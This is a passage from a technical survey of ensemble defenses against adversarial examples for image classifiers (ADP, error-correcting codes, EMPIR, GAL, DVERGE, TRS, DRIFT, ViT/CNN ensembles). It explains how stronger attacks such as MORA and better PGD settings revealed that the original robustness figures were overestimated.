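| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
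| Boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The larger steps caused the biggest drop. Ten of them can cover 3ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. Running more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggests that PGD had converged. Restarting from new random points found perturbations that the first attempt had missed.

PGD still failed on some images, so Tramèr and colleagues switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack. It starts with an image that the ensemble already misclassifies, in this case one made by PGD with a larger budget of 0.15. It then follows the boundary between correctly and incorrectly classified images, moving closer to the original until the perturbation fits the allowed budget. Starting from a misclassified image lets the attack find adversarial images that are hard to reach from the clean one.

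Pang and colleagues had also shown that ADP made perturbations transfer less between members. That finding is consistent with the 0% result, since low transfer does not guarantee joint robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues did not attack ADP combined with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues had reported 36.2% for that combination at a budget of 0.02, against 32.8% for adversarial training alone, but they used the same ten short steps for this comparison.

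### Error-correcting codes: members with different tasks

Error-correcting codes represent each message sent over a noisy channel by a string of bits, called a codeword. The codewords differ from one another in many places, so a receiver can still recognize one after noise has flipped a few bits. Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), treated an adversarial perturbation as this kind of noise. Their networks predict the bits of a codeword, and the ensemble chooses the class whose codeword best matches the predictions.

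Here is a small code for four classes, with one network for each bit:

| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first network learns to separate cats and dogs from ships and trucks, the second to separate cats and ships from dogs and trucks, and so on. Any two codewords differ in at least three bits. If an attack on a picture of a cat flips only bit 2, the networks output 101100, which is one bit away from "cat" and two from "truck", so the answer is still "cat". If the attack flips bit 1 as well, the output is 001100, and "truck" becomes the closest match.

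For CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami used codes of 16, 32 and 64 bits in which any two codewords differ in exactly half their bits, whereas ordinary one-hot labels differ in only two bits. A 32-bit code can therefore correct any seven wrong bits, provided the bits fail separately. Verma and Swami recognized that the code offers much less protection if one perturbation flips many bits at once. To make the errors less correlated, they divided the code among four separate networks, each of which predicted a quarter of the bits.

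With the 32-bit code, robust accuracy under PGD was 57.4%, compared with 47.0% for an adversarially trained network with 17 times as many parameters. A review published by NeurIPS (2019) called the results very promising, particularly those on CIFAR-10.

Neither the 16-bit error-correcting code nor the use of separate networks improved accuracy much alone. Under the same attack, an ordinary network scored 7.0%, a single network with the 16-bit code 9.9%, and separate networks without an error-correcting code 10.0%. Combining the two raised accuracy to 51.5%. Verma and Swami credited the greater distance between codewords and the lower correlation between bits. In hindsight, much of the increase probably came from the attack failing.

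#### How the arithmetic hid the gradient

In the original paper, the defense kept nearly 40% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same flat gray, and no classifier can then be right about more than roughly one image in ten. The attack must therefore have missed perturbations that would have lowered accuracy further. Verma and Swami instead concluded that their defense did not rely on gradient masking, because accuracy fell toward zero at larger budgets.

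Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. Each network's raw scores pass through a function that flattens at both ends. The program then combines the results, takes a logarithm and applies softmax, and the attacker's loss takes another logarithm. Each of these steps can lose numerical precision.

The best ensembles used the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as their flattening function, which stays between −1 and 1. At a raw score of 10, its value is about 1 − 0.000000004. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, so the computed slope, 1 − tanh², is zero. A confident network then contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a small change to the image would alter its raw score a lot. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so when the true slope is tiny but not zero, rounding errors can determine which way a pixel moves.

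The remedy was to attack the raw scores. Tramèr and colleagues removed the flattening function and the logarithm that followed it. In effect, the score for class k became

sₖ = Σᵢ Cₖᵢ · zᵢ

where zᵢ is the raw score for bit i, and Cₖᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on that bit of the codeword for class k. They also replaced the usual loss with the one from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which compares the true class's score directly with the highest score among the others. These changes brought robust accuracy below 20% at a budget of 0.031.

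The attack that got below 5% targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, started five searches per label from different random points, and counted a success at any of the 100 steps instead of only at the last. This took up to 4,500 steps per image. None of these techniques was new, and the last round of changes would have helped against almost any defense.

*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar defense, developed independently. It uses a code chosen to make the members' tasks as different as possible, which is meant to reduce transfer between them, and trains the members jointly. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this version.

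### EMPIR: members with different numerical precision

Networks normally store each number in 32 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory and time, and some earlier studies had found that low-precision networks were harder to attack but less accurate on clean images. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combined one full-precision network with two low-precision ones under a majority vote, aiming for both accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, both low-precision members used 2 bits for their activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. One used 4 bits for its weights and the other used 2.

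With k bits, the network rounds an activation a between 0 and 1 to

round((2ᵏ − 1) · a) / (2ᵏ − 1)

With 2 bits, the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An activation of 0.40 rounds to 1/3, and still does if an attacker raises it to 0.45. But raising an activation from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the rounded value from 1/3 to 2/3. Rounding erases most small changes but greatly enlarges a few, and it does little to stop an attacker who can find those few. As with JPEG, rounding also has zero slope almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a substitute gradient, and EMPIR's own test code included one.

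Sen and colleagues reported that EMPIR raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images by 15.2 percentage points, averaged over four attacks of very different strength.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | One full-precision network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.54% | 72.56% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 13.38% | 48.51% |
| BIM | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 10.28% | 20.45% |
| PGD | 10.69% | 13.55% |

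An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so the relevant figure for EMPIR is 13.55%, a gain of at most about 3 points over the single network. Even that figure looks doubtful, because the attacks were probably not working at full strength. All of them except Carlini and Wagner's had a budget of 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. That should be enough to fool an undefended network on nearly every image, but the single network still classified about 10% correctly.

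The gradient that Sen and colleagues used for the vote may have weakened the attack. At each step, they averaged the gradients of only the members that had voted for the winning class. Suppose the first two members correctly answer "cat" and the third answers "dog". The attack then targets only the first two, and the third may switch back to "cat". The group of members under attack can also change abruptly whenever a vote changes.

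Tramèr and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of all three members and ran PGD on the result. In 100 steps, at less than a third of the original budget, this left 1.5% of the images correctly classified. They knew the average was an imperfect stand-in for the vote, since an overconfident member can sway the average but has only one vote. They had planned to build a better loss if this one failed, but didn't need to. Replacing the vote with an average had also worked against SHIELD.

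They did not attack the three members separately, so it is unclear whether low precision made any member harder to fool. Sen and colleagues did compare different mixtures on MNIST under the fast gradient sign method. The mixed ensemble kept 67% accuracy, three low-precision networks kept 57%, and three full-precision networks kept 31%. These results favor mixing, but a single-step attack is a poor test of networks whose gradients are only approximate.

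### What the new attacks establish

The three original evaluations overestimated robustness for different reasons. The attack on ADP stopped too early, while the attacks on the codes and probably EMPIR followed poor gradients. These two problems need different checks. A tester can check whether an attack has converged by adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. That would have shown immediately that the ADP figure was too high, but it could easily have missed the problem with the codes, since extra steps don't help where the computed gradient is zero. Testing the codes with a very large perturbation budget revealed the problem.

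The new results show that these ensembles had little or no robustness at the budgets tested. Different wrong-label preferences, tasks or numerical precision are therefore not enough to protect an ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues say that some version of these techniques might still improve robustness.

The experiments don't show whether diversity helped a little. Tramèr and colleagues did not run the stronger attacks on matching ensembles without the diversity methods, and once accuracy is near zero, a small advantage would not be visible in the results. A better comparison would measure the smallest perturbation that fools each ensemble, as He and colleagues did in 2017. In the linear model, three members with perpendicular gradients need a perturbation 1.73 times as large as a single member does. ADP could have achieved some of that increase and still scored 0% at a budget of 0.01. The diversity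 methods may also have failed to reduce the correlation between members' input gradients, which is the correlation that matters to a joint attack. None of the three original papers reports it.

### ADP and the codes against black-box attackers

Low transfer between members might still help against an attacker who has none of the weights. *Beware the Black-Box* tested this for ADP and for the error-correcting codes on CIFAR-10. In the weaker attack, the attacker trained a substitute network on the original training images and computed perturbations on it. In the stronger attack, the attacker queried the defense for labels on those images, trained the substitute on those labels, and added new images for further queries. The table gives robust accuracy under untargeted attacks. MIM is PGD with momentum.

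| Attack | One undefended network | ADP | Error-correcting codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no queries | 45.5% | 48.5% | 55.4% |
| MIM, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| PGD, with queries | 37.4% | 22.6% | 40.7% |
| MIM, with queries | 25.9% | 14.7% | 22.9% |

When the attacker could not query the defense, ADP was about as robust as a single undefended network. With queries, ADP was 11 to 15 points less robust, although it was slightly more accurate on clean images. The gap was wider when the attacker had only half or three-quarters of the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ADP and the undefended network performed about equally. The codes did better than a single network in some tests and worse in others.

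The researchers could not explain ADP's poor result on CIFAR-10. They used three ResNet-56 networks, which are larger than the members Pang and colleagues used, and did not test three such networks trained without ADP. The poor result could therefore come from ADP's training or from something about copying an ensemble in general. In either case, ADP's lower transfer between members did not extend to this attack. The perturbations came from a network outside the ensemble, and ADP's training loss only makes the members differ from one another.

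## Members trained to have different input gradients

A joint attack follows the members' input gradients, so some researchers have tried to make those gradients point in different directions. GAL (gradient alignment loss), from 2019, penalizes members whose gradients are aligned. DVERGE, from 2020, trains each member on images altered to fool the others. TRS, from 2021, penalizes large gradients as well as similar ones. All three beat ordinary ensembles in black-box tests, where low transfer helps most. But without adversarial training, all three fell below 5% accuracy against a strong joint attack from 2022 at the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10.

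Unless stated otherwise, budgets in this section are ℓ∞ limits on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is about 8/255.

### GAL: a penalty on aligned gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed GAL in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. Let gᵢ be the gradient of member i's loss Jᵢ with respect to the image. The penalty for N members is

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) ), summed over all pairs of members a and b

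and training minimizes

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ(x, y) + λ · GAL

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted to reduce the highest cosine between any two members. A maximum depends on one pair at a time and is slow to minimize, so they used a smooth approximation that depends on every pair. If three pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0 and 0, the first pair gets about 55% of the weight in the minimization and the others get 22% each.

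The approximation is loose because a cosine can only range from −1 to 1. Three perpendicular gradients give a penalty of 1.10. If two members have identical gradients and the third has the opposite one, the penalty is only slightly worse, at 1.24. Yet a perturbation made for either of the first two members would probably fool the other as well.

GAL also requires changing the networks' activation function. The common ReLU activation outputs zero for every negative input, so many gradient entries are zero and the penalty provides little training signal. Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

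GAL was designed only for black-box attacks. The attacker in its evaluation knew the training data and the network design, trained a separate five-member ensemble, and used it to compute perturbations. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Five-member ensemble | Without GAL | With GAL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 85.7% | 96.9% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.7% | 16.9% |
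| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20), ε = 0.03 | 8.6% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20), ε = 0.09 | 3.2% | 11.7% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. The white-box figures for GAL come from later studies, starting with DVERGE.

### DVERGE: training on images that fool the other members

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the theory that networks rely partly on non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person, and a small perturbation can change them. If two members rely on the same patterns, one perturbation fools both. DVERGE therefore finds the patterns that each member relies on and trains the other members not to rely on them.

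Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a truck, x, and one of a cat, xₛ. DVERGE alters the cat photograph until member j responds to it much as it does to the truck:

x′ⱼ = the image z that minimizes ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x)‖², with ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here hⱼ is the output of one layer of member j, and training picks a new layer at random in each pass through the data. A person still sees a cat in x′ⱼ, but member j will probably label it "truck". Every other member i then trains on the altered photograph with its correct label, yₛ = "cat":

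Lᵢ = Σ ℓᵢ( x′ⱼ, yₛ ), summed over all members j other than i

Yang and colleagues first considered maximizing member i's loss on the label "truck". That loss has no upper limit, so training could have diverged.

Adversarial training trains each member on attacks against itself, which discourages it from using any non-robust features. DVERGE lets a member keep such features if they differ from those of the other members, so the ensemble loses less accuracy on clean images. Training three members with DVERGE took 10.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 7.5 hours for GAL, 11.5 for adversarial training and one for ordinary training.

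#### Transfer, black-box and white-box results

To measure transfer, Yang and colleagues attacked each member of a three-member CIFAR-10 ensemble with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03. With DVERGE, only 3–6% of the perturbations fooled another member. With GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members, which suggests that the penalty had left that pair aligned.

For the black-box test, they used several attacks on ordinary ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and counted an image as correct only if the defense classified all 30 correctly. For the white-box test, they ran 50 steps of PGD on the defended ensemble from five random starts. Each cell gives the result for three members, then for eight.

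| CIFAR-10 ensemble | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% / 94.4% | 0% / 0% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 0% / 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% / 92.4% | 39.8% / 21.7% | 9.3% / 38.8% | 0% / 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% / 91.1% | 51.0% / 65.0% | 37.4% / 56.5% | 2.2% / 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% / 79.4% | 73.2% / 74.9% | 69.1% / 70.9% | 48.2% / 48.9% |
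| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% / 85.0% | 75.3% / 76.8% | 71.4% / 72.3% | 44.1% / 40.8% |

Low transfer between members did not make the three-member DVERGE ensemble robust to a joint attack. At a budget of 0.03, a perturbation made for one member almost never fooled another, but PGD on the average of all three reduced accuracy to 2.2%.

DVERGE did much better in the black-box test, but how well it did depended on the attacker's substitute models. When the attacker trained substitute ensembles with DVERGE too, the eight-member ensemble's accuracy at 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. The same change cut GAL's accuracy from 21.7% to 5.4%.

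Lower transfer between members did not always make the ensemble more robust. When Yang and colleagues altered the training images using only the output layer, perturbations transferred less than when they used an early layer, but the ensemble was also less accurate under attack. Its accuracy was 37.3% instead of 50.7% in the black-box test, and 33.5% instead of 39.3% in the white-box test at a perturbation size of 0.01. They found that using early layers had made each member harder to fool directly, so at least part of DVERGE's white-box gain comes from stronger individual members rather than from differences between them.

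Transfer also depended on the number of members. When Yang and colleagues trained five members with the larger alterations that had worked best for three, 79% of the perturbations made for one member fooled another. The researchers could not explain this result.

### TRS: why low gradient similarity needs smoothness

GAL's penalty compares gradients only at the training images, but an attack changes the image, and the gradients may change with it. *TRS* (2021), by Zhuolin Yang, Linyi Li and colleagues, analyzes how much this matters.

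A model is β-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most β times the ℓ2 distance between any two images. Suppose two members' gradients are perpendicular at the original image, and an attacker moves a distance d straight along the first member's gradient. If the second member were linear, its loss would not change. If it is β-smooth, its loss can still rise by up to βd²/2. For d = 1, this limit is 0.25 when β = 0.5 and 5 when β = 10. With the larger β, the second member's gradient can turn toward the first's almost immediately, so the same perturbation may fool both.

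Two members can have perpendicular input gradients almost everywhere and still be fooled by the same perturbations. For example, their decision boundaries could be staircases that climb the same diagonal, one flat wherever the other rises. The boundaries would be perpendicular nearly everywhere, but with small enough steps they would almost coincide, so a perturbation that crosses one would usually cross the other. A smooth model cannot have such a boundary, because its gradient would have to turn 90 degrees at every corner.

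#### The bounds on transfer

The TRS researchers proved an upper and a lower bound on the chance that a targeted perturbation fools two models, F and G. They count a transfer when both models classify the original image correctly and both give the altered image the attacker's target label. The budget ε is an ℓ2 limit here. The upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB·(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε² )

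where

- ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean images,
- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model has for the target label on an original image,
- B is the greatest length of any gradient, and
- S_max is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients for any image and label.

The bound holds only when the denominator is positive. It implies that transfer is rare if both models fit the clean data well, the target label starts out very unlikely, and the models' gradients are small, dissimilar and slow to change.

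Gradient similarity has a surprisingly small effect on the bound. As S_max falls from 1 to 0, the factor after εB falls only from 2 to 1.71. If ℓ_min is 3, εB is 1, the two average losses add up to 0.1 and βε² is 0.2, the bound is 12.5% for models with parallel gradients and 9.1% for models with perpendicular ones. If the perpendicular models are less smooth, with βε² = 1, their bound rises to 34%.

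The proof uses the fact that no single direction can line up with two dissimilar gradients, however that direction was computed. The upper bound therefore also covers perturbations computed on both models together, which transfer tests don't cover. The small effect of similarity agrees with the earlier linear model, in which perpendicular gradients increased the size of a joint attack on two members by a factor of only 1.41.

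The lower bound is

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − (ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)) / (c_G + ε) − (ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)) · √(2 − 2S_min)

Here α is the attack's failure rate on F, and η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on clean images. S_min is the lowest cosine between their gradients. The terms c_F and c_G each depend on how much the attack changes that model's loss, the length of that model's gradient, and β. If the gradients are nearly parallel everywhere, a perturbation that reliably fools F must often fool G too. The last term grows as the gradients become less similar, until the bound no longer guarantees any transfer.

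Both bounds use worst cases over all possible images, which are very hard to compute for a deep network. The bounds guided the design of the training loss but do not certify any particular ensemble.

#### The training loss and its results

For each pair of members, TRS adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

λₐ · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max ( ‖g_F(x̂)‖₂ + ‖g_G(x̂)‖₂ ), over all x̂ within a small ℓ∞ distance of x

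The first term is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. TRS uses the absolute value of the cosine because an ordinary cosine, as in GAL, rewards opposite gradients, which would make the two members contradict each other. The second term uses PGD to find the nearby image where the gradients are longest, and penalizes their length there. Shorter gradients limit B directly, and for common networks they also limit β.

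The researchers tested versions of TRS with parts of the penalty removed. The table shows white-box accuracy under 50 steps of PGD.

| Ensemble | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity penalty, and gradient length at x only | 73.4% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS | 93.0% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| DVERGE, in the same test | 69.2% | 37.1% | 10.5% |

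Low similarity alone gave no white-box robustness. Testing only with a weaker attack would not have shown this, because the similarity-only ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the single-step fast gradient sign method at a perturbation budget of 0.02.

The researchers report that the smoothness term contributed slightly more than the similarity term and that both were necessary. But shorter gradients also make each member harder to fool on its own, and the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from this rather than from less transfer.

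When PGD attacks generated on one member were tested on the others, with perturbation budgets of 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, only DVERGE and TRS had low transfer. GAL had higher transfer despite its similar cosine penalty. In a black-box test with perturbations generated on ordinary ensembles, TRS kept over 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.06, while every other ensemble tested was below 6%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, TRS kept over 85% accuracy and DVERGE kept 20.2%.

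### MORA: a joint attack that reweighs the members

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) argued in *MORA* that standard white-box attacks had made these defenses look more robust than they were, partly because the members' gradients can cancel one another out.

#### How gradients cancel

Suppose an attacker sums the ordinary losses of three members. At one pixel, the slope of the loss is +3 for member A and −1 for both B and C. The sum is +1, so PGD raises the pixel value. If A already gives the wrong label with near certainty, this step gains almost nothing from A and moves B and C back toward the correct label. Later steps may have the same effect, because the ordinary loss keeps rising after a member misclassifies the input. Training members to have different gradients makes such conflicts more common.

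Attacking the average of the members' probabilities avoids some of this waste, but softmax shrinks gradients much as tanh did in the error-correcting codes. A member that assigns 99.99% probability to the right label contributes almost no gradient, even if its raw scores are easy to change.

#### The attack step by step

At each step, MORA first computes every member's lead kₘ, which is the score of the true label minus the highest other score, and the ensemble's lead k_E. If k_E is zero or negative, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise each member gets a weight:

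λₘ = ∂k_E / ∂kₘ if kₘ > 0, and λₘ = 0 if the member is already fooled

The derivative measures how much the ensemble's lead would change if the member's lead changed slightly. MORA then mixes the weighted raw scores zₘ of the members with the ensemble's own scores z_E,

β · norm( Σₘ λₘ zₘ ) + (1 − β) · norm( z_E )

and changes the image to increase the loss of this mixture. The function "norm" divides the scores by their lead, so that neither part dominates merely because its numbers are larger. The constant β, which has nothing to do with smoothness here, sets the balance between the two parts, and the attack tries five values from 0 to 1. Each step follows the sign of the gradient, with some momentum from earlier steps, and the step size shrinks from 2ε toward zero. The strongest version also aims at each of the nine wrong labels in turn.

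In the example above, member A gets a weight of zero. If B and C have equal weights, their slopes now add up to a negative number, so the attack lowers the pixel value and makes progress against both. The joint attack by He and colleagues in 2017 also ignored networks it had already fooled.

When the ensemble averages probabilities, the derivative also gives more weight to members that are close to changing their answer. With two classes, a member that gives the true label a probability of 60% gets 24 times the weight of one that gives it 99%. Yu and colleagues softened the probabilities in their experiments by dividing the scores by 5 before the softmax, which reduces that ratio to 1.2. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from dropping fooled members and working with raw scores. Without reweighing, the attack on DVERGE and GAL was faster at first but made little progress after about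 ten steps.

#### Failing while most members are right

Unless the members vote, a few confidently wrong members can outweigh the rest, as in the earlier "cat" and "dog" example. Yu and colleagues found that fooling two of eight members was usually enough to fool an ensemble that combined logits, while an ensemble that averaged probabilities usually took three.

The number of members an attacker must fool is a poor guide to how hard the attack is. Voting requires the attacker to fool about half of the members, but it was the least robust combination rule for most of the defenses. With eight DVERGE members and a budget of 0.01, accuracy under MORA was 46.1% with voting, 55.6% with averaged probabilities and 60.5% with combined logits.

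#### Robust accuracy before and after MORA

Yu and colleagues attacked ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10. The next table covers ensembles that average their members' probabilities and were trained without adversarial training. It includes ADP, whose members favor different wrong labels. "Before" is the accuracy in the defense's original evaluation or a rerun of it.

| No adversarial training | Members | Before, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.01 | MORA, ε = 0.01 | MORA, ε = 0.03 |
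|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 29.1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 8 | 20.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 3 | 19.5% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 8 | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 47.4% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 2.3% |
| TRS | 3 | 19.7% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 8 | 23.6% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 0.0% |

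Reweighing explains only part of these drops. AutoAttack, which treats the ensemble as a single model, had already produced most of the drop for ADP and for three-member GAL. MORA's advantage over AutoAttack was largest for eight-member GAL, at 10 points, and MORA needed fewer than a third as many steps.

Eight-member DVERGE is the main exception at the small budget, where its accuracy under MORA was only 4 points below the original figure. At a budget of 0.02 it had 16.9% accuracy, while no other ensemble in the table had more than 3%. Yu and colleagues think this is because DVERGE trains on adversarial images, much as adversarial training does.

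Yu and colleagues had no trained TRS networks available, so they produced the TRS figures by training their own with the published code. Their ensembles classified only about 70% of clean images correctly, and the three-member ensemble kept 14.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% in the TRS paper's own test. Either the original result is hard to reproduce or the retraining went wrong, so the table is weak evidence about the ensembles tested in the TRS paper.

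Among adversarially trained ensembles, Yu and colleagues attacked only versions of DVERGE. These figures are for the full budget of 0.03, again with averaged probabilities.

| DVERGE with adversarial training | No attack | Before, ε = 0.03 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.03 | MORA, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 83.78% | 45.09% | 42.70% | 42.65% |
| 5 members | 86.09% | 42.57% | 40.85% | 40.75% |
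| 8 members | 86.69% | 40.80% | 39.40% | 39.35% |

The original figures were nearly right, and MORA did almost no better than AutoAttack. *LOTOS* (2024), which proposes a later ensemble method, notes that more recent work has added adversarial training to earlier diversity methods.

Yang and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to the DVERGE loss, which is a sum over the other members, so each new member increases its weight relative to the adversarial training loss. This explains the drop better than Yu and colleagues' conclusion that larger ensembles can be less robust. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ensembles with adversarial training alone kept 48–49% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, whether they had three, five or eight members. Those ensembles were also more robust at this budget than the ones that added DVERGE, so diversity improved accuracy on clean images but somewhat reduced white-box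 robustness.

### DRIFT: input filters with divergent gradients

The most recent defense of this kind is *DRIFT*, which Amira Guesmi and Muhammad Shafique published in 2025. It is unrelated to the robot attack of the same name. DRIFT leaves a pretrained ImageNet classifier unchanged, puts four small trainable filters in front of it, and picks one filter at random for each input. Each filter with the classifier behind it counts as one member, so the members share nearly all their weights.

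A filter adds a small correction to the image, which it computes with two convolution layers. The training loss has four parts:

L = α·L_CE + β₁·L_JS + β₂·L_LVJP + λ·L_adv

L_CE is the ordinary loss, which keeps clean images correctly classified. L_JS compares how two filters pass the same random signal v back to the image. It is the average of cos²(Jᵢᵀv, Jⱼᵀv), where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of filter i. L_LVJP makes the same kind of comparison for the whole path from image to class scores, using random combinations of the scores. Both terms are lowest when the signals passed back to the image are perpendicular. L_adv trains the filters on images made by running PGD on the classifier without filters.

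Guesmi and Shafique claim that low gradient similarity limits transfer. Their theorem bounds the expected success of a perturbation made for one filter against another by a constant times εGρ, where G is the largest gradient norm and ρ is the average squared cosine between the filters' gradients. They only sketch the proof, and the result looks too strong. The bound is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, but a perturbation can still transfer because of curvature, which TRS accounts for.

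#### The adaptive attacks

The DRIFT paper tested its own defense against 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. At each step, the attack averaged the gradient over five random draws of the defense, as in EOT. A second version also used BPDA, replacing the filters with the identity function on the backward pass.

| Robust accuracy | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
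| No attack | 84.66% | 80.96% | 82.42% | 80.48% |
| PGD with EOT | 53.78% | 50.40% | 48.15% | 56.74% |
| PGD with EOT and BPDA | 60.19% | 53.68% | 57.22% | 64.17% |

BPDA weakened the attack on all four networks. The filters are differentiable, so approximating them only replaces correct gradients with less accurate ones. Guesmi and Shafique use the BPDA figures to describe DRIFT's adaptive robustness, but the lower figures, from the attack without BPDA, are the relevant ones.

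Five draws were also too few. In a separate test on ViT-B/16, DRIFT's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 57.62% with five draws to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty. At 8/255 it fell from 37.51% to 18.47%. Accuracy was still falling at twenty draws, so even 38.57% may be too high. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, the attacker could instead compute the exact average of the gradients through all four filters, which would take less work than five draws.

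This also makes it hard to tell from DRIFT's ablation how much gradient divergence helps. Accuracy on ResNet-v2 under PGD with EOT rose from 3.70% without the two separation terms to 53.78% with both. But when the filters' gradients point in different directions, an average over five draws is a noisier estimate of the true gradient. The separation terms may therefore have made the attack less accurate without removing as many adversarial images as the figures suggest.

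Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking. The gradients were neither very small nor very large, they agreed with measured changes in the loss, and the loss surface around an image looked smooth. But they plotted that surface by averaging 128 random draws and using the same draws at every point. The plot shows that a smooth average gradient exists, but it doesn't show that five draws are enough to find it.

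On ResNet-v2, an attack that ignored DRIFT and targeted the unfiltered classifier reduced accuracy to 53.44%, slightly lower than adaptive PGD did. An adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the defense is probably weaker than it could be.

#### The test of transfer between filters

Guesmi and Shafique also computed perturbations through one filter and tested them on each of the others, using 40 steps of PGD at 4/255. Accuracy was 71–77% on ViT-B/16 and 58–66% on ResNet-v2. It varied more on Inception-v3, falling to 42.5% for one pair of filters. Guesmi and Shafique did not report accuracy when a filter was attacked directly, so readers cannot tell how much of this accuracy came from poor transfer and how much from each filter's own resistance.

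Each perturbation in this test used the gradients of a single filter, so the test was not a joint attack. As with DVERGE, low transfer does not rule out a perturbation that fools all the filters. PGD with EOT is closer to a joint attack because it averages the gradients of all the filters over many draws, and it was more effective when it estimated that average more accurately.

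## Members with different architectures

GAL, DVERGE and TRS all train networks of one design to behave differently. An ensemble can also combine networks that process images in different ways. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond only to local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and passes them through self-attention layers, which combine information from all the patches. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested an ensemble with one member of each kind. Perturbations transferred poorly between the two, and the ensemble did well against black-box attacks, but a joint white-box attack fooled both members on most images.

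### Transfer between transformers and convolutional networks

Mahmood and colleagues compared vision transformers (ViT), ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are large convolutional networks. The ViT and BiT models were both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.062 (about 16/255) on ImageNet. At these budgets, every network fell to 0% accuracy when attacked alone with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

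To measure transfer between two networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three attacks on one network, and kept the highest error rate on the other. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Perturbation made for | Fools ViT-L-16 | Fools BiT-M-R101x3 | Fools ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 89.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 13.7% | 100.0% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 11.2% | 85.7% |

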